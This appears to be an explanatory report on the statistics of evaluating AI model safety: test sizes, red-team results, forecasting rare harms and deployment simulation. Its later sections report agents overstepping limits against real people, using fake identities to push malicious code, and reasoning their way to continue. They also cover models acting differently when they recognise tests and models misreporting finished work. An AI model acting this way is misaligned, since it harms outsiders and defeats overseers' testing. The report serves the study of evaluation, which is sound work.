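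| Unsafe model has under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The example developer would have to run about 4,800 clean prompts to reach the 0.09 it needs if "unsafe" means one harmful answer in 1,000. It would need about 480, which it already has, if "unsafe" means one in 100, and about 48,000 if it means one in 10,000. The developer therefore has to say what harm rate it considers unsafe before anyone can judge whether its test was large enough.

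Defining "safe" as half the unsafe rate makes less difference. Even if a safe model never did harm, 520 clean prompts would give a likelihood ratio of 0.59 for unsafe over safe, with an unsafe rate of one in 1,000.

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent tests. Even if all of them come back clean, they cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers should then stop enlarging the test and rely on other kinds of evidence. A developer with a larger budget could lower this threshold, but each tenfold reduction would still require ten times as many tests.

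Whether one failure is more informative than any number of successes, as people often assume, depends on the harm rate. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of one in 1,000, a single harmful answer raises the odds that the model is unsafe by about half (a likelihood ratio of 1.54), while a clean record lowers them by about a quarter. But if the unsafe rate is one in 100, an unsafe model would give about five harmful answers and a safe one two or three. A clean record would then be strong evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. Even a single failure would count in the model's favour, with a ratio of about 0.15, because an unsafe model would probably have failed more often. Kaur calculates that, for 520 prompts, a clean record is the stronger evidence whenever the unsafe rate is above 1.33 in 1,000.

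This comparison is about how often a model does harm. If the developer instead wants to know whether the model can do harm at all, one reproducible failure nearly settles the question, while a clean record is very weak evidence that it can't. This may be the more important question for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, since one successful user could be enough.

### Tests that separate safe from unsafe models

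Fixed lists of prompts are a weak way to find rare failures. Skilled testers who adapt to a model's answers can do much better, and Kaur's formula also applies to their results. Its inputs are the probability that the testers would get harmful output from an unsafe model and the probability that they would get it from a safe one.

If testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 90%, or 0.11. That one failure is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list at an unsafe rate of one in 1,000. If the testers would instead succeed against 90% of both kinds, they would fail equally often against each, so the ratio is 1 and a failure doesn't change the odds. If they would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts together would have a ratio of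 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than a single failure by the first team. These percentages are illustrations, and Kaur did not measure them for any real team.

A high success rate against past models is therefore not enough to make a team's failure meaningful. A developer can estimate the team's success rate against unsafe models by having the team attack a model the developer knows is dangerous, which scientists would call a positive control. Kaur reports that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often testers succeed against them. The success rate against safe models is harder to estimate, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe.

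Adaptive tests are easy to miscount. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each to the last answer, has run one test, because the prompts all follow from one line of attack. A second test would require starting over with a different person or a new approach.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported two trials of classifiers, separate programs that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the system, and none found a single technique that made it answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using a single technique for every level.

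The first record is weaker than its total hours suggest. If each participant counts as one test, the rule of three allows a success rate of up to 1.6% per person. The public trial's rate was 1.2%, or 0.3% for the single technique, so both are consistent with the earlier result. The first trial would have had an 11% chance of ending with no successes if the true rate had been 1.2%, and a 58% chance if it had been 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the two trials set different tasks and Anthropic had changed the system to refuse fewer harmless requests. But a developer could not have concluded from the first trial that a larger group would also fail.

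### The size of existing test sets

Kaur compared eight widely used test sets, containing between 250 and 2,100 items, with these requirements. Seven are large enough that a model with an unsafe rate of one in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of passing, but none is large enough for a rate of one in 1,000. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, a model with an unsafe rate of one in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of a clean record.

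Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. If a new version cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and one on the largest of the eight sets has a 59% chance. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance.

The audit measures the size of the test sets, not their quality. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight, based on sparse published estimates. Two of the sets don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight as evidence for the same kind of release decision. Any reasonable change to the assumed rates would alter the exact percentages, but the sets would still be too small for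 rare harms.

Kaur's larger conclusion, that no feasible test can rule out very rare harms, has a different weakness. It assumes that the number of tests needed rises in proportion to how rare the harm is. Testers who learn from each answer, or who use another model to search for weaknesses, might find rare failures in fewer tests. Kaur calls this the most important open question about the result. A developer that relied on such a method would still have to show that it finds a model's known failures.

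### Prompts that resemble one another

The calculations for fixed lists assume that the prompts are independent. In practice, test writers often start with a few dozen templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (family size − 1) × correlation

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten with a weak correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. With families of 25 and the same correlation, it falls to about 153. If the prompts in each family of ten always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be 52, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%.

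The effective sample size is a guide to how much information is missing, but Kaur warns against putting it into the formula for an exact upper bound. With 274, that formula gives about 1.1%. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family and gives about 0.8% for the same families. Both figures are well above 0.57%.

The developer cannot estimate the strength of the correlation from a clean record, because every answer has the same score. They have to estimate it from models that failed some of the prompts, or assume a high value to be cautious.

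Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to make the correction. In 2023, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model reported that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Taken at face value, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often an individual response, which is what a user receives, was harmful. Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI companies and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful answers and an exact total.

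### After a failure is found and fixed

Tests often find a failure, and the developer then fixes it and tests again. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied how long the second test should be. Their example was software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor when something went wrong. It was allowed to fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000, and showing this with 99% confidence took 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so after any failure the developer had to repair the software and test it again.

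One option is to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test, but Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient. The regulator in their example considered it cautious because it gives no credit for anything the software did before it failed. However, it also ignores an early failure, which is evidence that the software is bad. A company that could repeat the test as often as it liked would also pass eventually, however unreliable its software was.

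They instead count all the tests together. They start by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely. On that assumption, 6,635 tests with one failure give the same 99% confidence. If the failure comes on the 1,000th test, the repaired software must pass another 5,635. The number is 6,634 if the failure comes on the first test and 2,033 if it comes on the last of the original 4,602.

Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, because a bound on the failure rate does not directly predict how the system will behave. After 4,602 clean tests, there is a 99% probability that the system will also handle the next 46 emergencies correctly. If one test fails, it takes 9,229 tests in total to regain that 99% probability. Even if the failure comes on the last of the original 4,602 tests, the system needs another 4,627 clean tests, slightly more than in the first run.

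Both rules assume that the repair made no difference to the failure rate. This makes them too strict when the repair removed a real fault, but the developer usually cannot know how much of the failure rate that fault caused. The rules are too lenient if the repair introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system.

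Suppose the example model had given a harmful answer on its 100th prompt. By the more lenient rule, the developer would need about 824 prompts in total to reach the same upper bound of 0.57%, so the repaired model would have to pass another 724. These should be new prompts, since a model retrained on the ones it failed may have learned to handle only those. The risk of a bad repair is also greater than it was for the reactor, because retraining changes the numbers that produce all of a model's answers, including answers to prompts it previously handled well. Unless the developer can show that the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged, the earlier clean results may no longer apply, and the developer has good reason to run at least a full new test.

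### The limit for very rare failures

For some harms, even one failure in 100,000 uses would be far too many. Aviation has worked with very low failure targets for decades, and usually requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system at this limit would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

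Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability, but ever more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe this pattern in tests of a military command system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 22 times the average time then expected between failures. By the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that cause fewer failures. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood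 and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to demonstrate extremely high reliability in complex software, even by combining test results with other evidence.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than they would run in real use. A chat model partly fits, since a developer can run many copies at once. By the rule of three, showing that the harm rate is below one in a billion takes three billion prompts with no harmful answers, as many conversations as the example model would hold in 30 weeks. A large company might be able to afford the computing power, but it would have more trouble writing three billion prompts that are not variations on a much smaller set, and judging the answers reliably. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

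The exception also does not apply to AI agents that spend hours on a task or act on real websites, because each test attempt takes much longer and may itself do harm.

### Adding prior knowledge

The rule of three uses only the test results. Bayesian methods can also use what a developer already knows about its model, but they normally need a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible harm rate. When tests find few or no failures, the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

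Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the prior that an assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design target". Many full priors are consistent with such a statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the system after the test.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) examines what road testing can show about the safety of self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. An earlier RAND Corporation study reached the same figure. The required mileage could be different for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car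 was 100 times safer than a human driver.

The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a car only just more dangerous than a human driver. This is the unsafe car most likely to pass the test, because a much more dangerous one would probably have killed someone. The assessor begins with odds of 1 to 9 that the car is unsafe and wants odds of 1 to 19, which is 95% confidence in its safety. That requires a likelihood ratio of 9/19, or about 0.47, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who began only 10% confident that the car was safe would need 476 million miles, many more than the rule of three requires.

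Suppose the developer of the example model wants to be 95% confident that the harm rate is below one in 1,000. By the same calculation, it needs 2,995 clean prompts if it has no prior knowledge of the rate, and about 755 if it is already 90% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

Prior knowledge can therefore replace three-quarters of the test, provided that the 90% figure is sound. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars this figure could come from a separate safety system, such as an emergency stop, that is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They do not expect it to come from the machine-learning system that drives the car, because nobody can yet prove such a system correct. Developers of language models have the same difficulty, and few parts of their products are as simple as an emergency stop.

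Strong prior confidence also makes failures more damaging. Zhao and colleagues consider how many miles a fleet that has had 43 fatal accidents would need to drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's method requires about five billion miles, but the conservative method, starting from the same 90% confidence, requires 79 billion. A car 100 times safer than a human would be very unlikely to have had so many accidents, so the accidents are strong evidence against the original belief.

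Assessors can treat the assumption of independent tests in the same way. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies an assessor who thinks tests are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that failures and successes cluster. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

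A very long clean record has two possible explanations. The system may be extremely reliable, or something about the test may be making every result come out the same way, perhaps because the cases are too easy or the scoring method misses failures. If the test is sound, a longer clean record requires a more reliable system, whereas a faulty test would produce a clean record of any length. As the record grows, an assessor who assumes the worst eventually finds a faulty test more plausible.

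*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) shows that the effect disappears if the assessor believes there is a real chance that the system has no faults. A simple reactor shutdown system could conceivably be free of faults, but a language model could not. The paper also finds that a record with a few failures can sometimes support more confidence than a clean one, because the failures show that the test can detect them. A developer can get some of this reassurance without waiting for its model to fail, by running the same test on a model it knows is unsafe. If that model also gets a clean record, the test is missing failures it should detect.

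### Thirty releases without a catastrophe

Developers have released many models without causing a catastrophe, but that record is only weak support for releasing another. If there have been thirty such releases, the rule of three still leaves a risk of up to about 10% per release plausible, which is far more than anyone would knowingly accept. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe.

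Thirty releases without a catastrophe are about 17 times less probable if the risk is 10% each time than if it is 1%, so they are strong evidence against the higher figure. But they do little to settle whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%, because the likelihood ratio for that comparison is 0.76, almost the same as for the 520 clean prompts. If the loss ratio is very high, a release could be acceptable at a risk of 0.1% but not at 1%.

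The thirty models have held billions of conversations, but counting conversations instead of models can overstate how much the record shows about a later model. The conversations are good evidence about the models that took part in them, but all the conversations with one model can be free of catastrophe for the same reason. If a model lacks the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon, a billion conversations with it will not produce one, and they provide little evidence about a later model that has that knowledge.

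The rule of three also assumes that every release carries the same risk, which is doubtful when each model can do more than the last. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far an old version's record can count as evidence for a new one. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which, with the strong prior described above, is just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version needs so many miles because the assessor's 90% confidence applied to the old design, and the assessor believes only that the new one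 is probably no worse.

For AI models, the 99% case is hard to defend. A developer that wants to rely on its past releases has to explain why the new model is no more dangerous than they were despite its added abilities, and that explanation can't come from the past releases themselves.

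## Correcting for the difference between tests and real use

A clean record means that a model answered one set of test prompts without a recorded failure. Before using it to predict how the model will behave in 100 million conversations a week, the example developer has to allow for far more chances to fail, for users who ask different things from the testers, and for a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers can now roughly estimate the effects of scale and of unrealistic prompts, but they have made much less progress with models that recognise tests.

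### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Testers usually give a model each prompt once and mark the answer as harmful or harmless. But chat models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first attempt may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the small probabilities of such answers to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

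For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question, normally by sampling many answers. They then convert p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line through them:

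log(share of prompts scoring at least s) = a × s + b

Extending the line estimates the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line, though it also allows other shapes.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts this way. The tenth most dangerous prompt produces harm once in 10,000 attempts, or 10^−4, and the most dangerous once in 1,000, or 10^−3. Going from the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by 0.75. A straight line on this scale means that each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75 again. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have an exponent of −2.25, or harm about once in 180 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 would produce harm about once in 50. If the developer had sampled only one answer per prompt,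 the original test would very probably have found no harm.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models of the time. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they came that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, so it more often overestimated it. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger 72% of the time.

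The forecasts' average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A developer using one of these forecasts would not know whether it was among the 72% or the 28%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers. They correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which some prompt in the larger set worked more than half the time even though no test prompt did.

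They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with a one in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 86%.

The method partly answers the question Kaur left open, whether testers can learn about rare failures without running a test large enough to contain them. It gets more information from each prompt than a pass or a fail, but it relies on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas going from 520 prompts to 100 million conversations extends the line by a factor of nearly 200,000. They also assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

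### Making the estimates cheaper

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 520 prompts would take 5.2 million answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often. They then correct for the difference by weighting each harmful answer:

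weight = probability of the answer from the real model / probability from the unsafe version

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the real model does harm. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate is then half of one in 5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of this size with 500 answers. If they sampled 500 answers from the real model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harm. Overall, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

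Testing a model with a single answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that it gives only rarely. Researchers put the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five small downloadable models, without trying to trick them. One version of Meta's Llama gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts per prompt. For the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%. A popular product may receive the same question 10,000 times even if each user asks it only once. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama did better than a model from Alibaba on small samples but worse after about 1,000 answers per prompt.

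Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst result on new prompts, with good accuracy. This was a fairly easy trial because they had made 25 rewordings of each question and split them at random between the test and the forecast, so most of the "new" prompts were rewordings of questions already in the test. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it on a hosted model without the developer's help. The five models were small and, unlike most current models, did not write out their reasoning before answering.

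### Replaying real conversations

The source of test prompts matters because rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings of the question, the chance was 19%. None of the rewordings was an attempt to get past the model's refusals, and ordinary users vary their wording at least as much. Developers cannot guess every wording in advance, but those with an earlier product already have a large collection of prompts from real users.

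OpenAI uses a method it calls Deployment Simulation to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model looks through the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counts the familiar ones. The share of replies that show a given behaviour is the forecast rate for that behaviour. Once the new model is public, OpenAI runs the same count on its real conversations and compares the result with the forecast.

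OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. These included forbidden content, such as sexual material or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

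A developer may care most about whether a behaviour will become more or less common than it was with the previous model. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, were correct in 7 of the 13, little better than chance. Tests made of difficult prompts can still find failures, but these results suggest that they poorly predict how often users will encounter those failures.

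Deployment Simulation does less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. When Williams and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall on the statistical measure they had chosen in advance. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, but nobody could have known beforehand which ones those would be. The method is most useful for warning of changes, and may add little for a model that behaves much like its predecessor. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also benefited from an improvement that OpenAI made to the method after releasing the model, although the researchers finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

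### A new misbehaviour and a large miss

The sycophantic GPT-4o update was released partly because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Deployment Simulation can help find harms that have no dedicated test, because nobody has to write prompts for a particular harm in advance. Williams and colleagues checked whether it would have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in ChatGPT during the period. GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They conclude that the automated audit would have found the problem before release. This evidence comes from a single retrospective check of a fairly common behaviour.

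The same behaviour then produced the largest error for GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. A developer can check its simulation by running it on a model it has already released and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. But a new product feature may create new differences that the developer discovers only after release.

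Rates can also drift while a model is in use. For most behaviours, they varied more during one model's period of service than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during this time, which may explain part of the variation. A single forecast for a model's whole life therefore implies too much stability, and recent conversations are probably a better basis for forecasts than old ones.

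### Agents and outside auditors

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and contacts other computers, because an agent acting on live systems can do the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They tried this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

At first, the simulated results were easy to recognise. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator a copy of the code, a record of the original session, examples of past results, and read-only access to outside services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Few outsiders could repeat this, because it depends on detailed records of earlier work. The judge was also built on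 the same model as the simulator, and may have missed faults that a stronger judge would notice.

Outsiders can use public conversations to study how models behave in ordinary chat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that predictions from this data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own data. Using the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time.

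This is useful for a regulator that has no access to private conversations, but it works much less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is finished. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, so they are very different from an agent's hours of work.

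### Harms that a replay cannot measure

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. For the example developer, if each conversation is one message, a harm just below that limit could happen nearly 500 times a week without appearing in the simulation. The search for unfamiliar misbehaviour had a higher limit of about 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 times a week. The rule of three applies here as it does to any other test. A replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million, however realistic the conversations are.

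These limits may be acceptable for common faults such as false claims about finished work, but they are far too high for help with a biological weapon, where one success could be enough. The conversations also excluded business customers, other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning serious harm may well be among those users.

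Old conversations also contain few requests that only the new model can fulfil. If a model is the first that can break into well-protected computers, people have had little reason to ask earlier models to do so, but they will start asking once they hear that the new one can. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a model whose abilities have suddenly increased. They also replace only one reply in each conversation, so they do not see how users would respond to the new model or how a harm might build up over weeks. Replacing several replies did not improve the forecasts in their early trials, but those trials covered only the rates of the same 20 behaviours.

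Deployment Simulation therefore complements attacks by skilled testers but does not replace them. The example developer could use it to estimate everyday faults and rely on expert testing for weapons-related risks.

### An agent that attacked a real person

Realistic prompts do not help much if a model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test. Such suspicions are hard to interpret, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, showed in July 2026.

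AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Mythos 5, which AISI had tested 43 times. The other run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

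In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, stopped the tests within about an hour, and found no evidence of resulting harm.

The test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents attacked outsiders even in some runs where they had what they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

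During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would be little evidence of how it treats real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore replayed the incident for AISI with a simulator in place of the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, like those agents commonly use on long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or stopped it and asked about the maintainer. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said, with about four additions, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When allowed to continue, it still carried on the attack in all 25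 runs with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm someone. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Even so, a test made up of direct questions would have made Mythos 5 look much better than it behaved. Many standard safety tests consist of single questions, so they may be weak evidence of how the same model will behave several hours into a difficult task.

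Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers now keep. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Every bad argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

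### When fewer attacks may not mean a safer model

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also recorded how often the models wrote in their reasoning that the results of their actions were fabricated, which was true.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
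|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Under 10% |

A model may attack more readily in a test if it thinks the world around it is fake, and the test will then overstate the danger. This may explain GPT-6 Astra's 32% result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in tests before its public release. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may instead hold back, in which case the test will understate the danger.

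Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers and users intend. Anthropic may have trained them to behave better, or they may have become better at detecting this kind of test. Either would reduce attacks, so the drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

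If Mythos 5.1 attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it did not recognise a test, and never when it did, it would have to recognise the test in about 199 of every 200 runs to bring the attack rate down from 60% to 0.3%. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some of the fall reflects real improvement. We cannot calculate how much, because nobody can directly observe how often the model recognised the test.

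Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but models can evidently work out more than they write down. Excluding the runs that mention a test would therefore not leave only those in which the model was unaware of it.

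This uncertainty limits what a clean record can prove. Suppose a safe model would always pass a test, and an unsafe one has a 30% chance of recognising that it is being tested and behaving well throughout. However many prompts the developer adds, the unsafe model still has at least a 30% chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.3. The example developer needs a ratio of 0.09 for a public release, so it would have to show that the chance of recognition is below 9%, which extra prompts of the same kind will not do.

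More realistic tests may reduce the difference between tests and real use. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of traditional test sessions as tests. In one group of traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 27% of sessions, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A replay of ordinary chat gives a model few clues that it is in a test, but also few chances to do something catastrophic. A scene written to offer such a chance is likely to look suspicious.

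Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model makes a remark about simulation, because models make such remarks outside tests too. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.1 Sol, which they cite, reports them in 0.76% of the company's internal use. A model that behaves well only when it believes its actions are real is dangerous if it can mistake real use for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, while a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

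Under this recommendation, an attack in a simulation counts against a model even if the model noticed the simulation, but good behaviour in a test it recognised counts only slightly in its favour. A developer could reasonably complain that this makes it hard for a model to pass. The asymmetry is easier to justify for an agent with access to other people's computers, where the loss ratio would be high, than for a chat model that can only write text.

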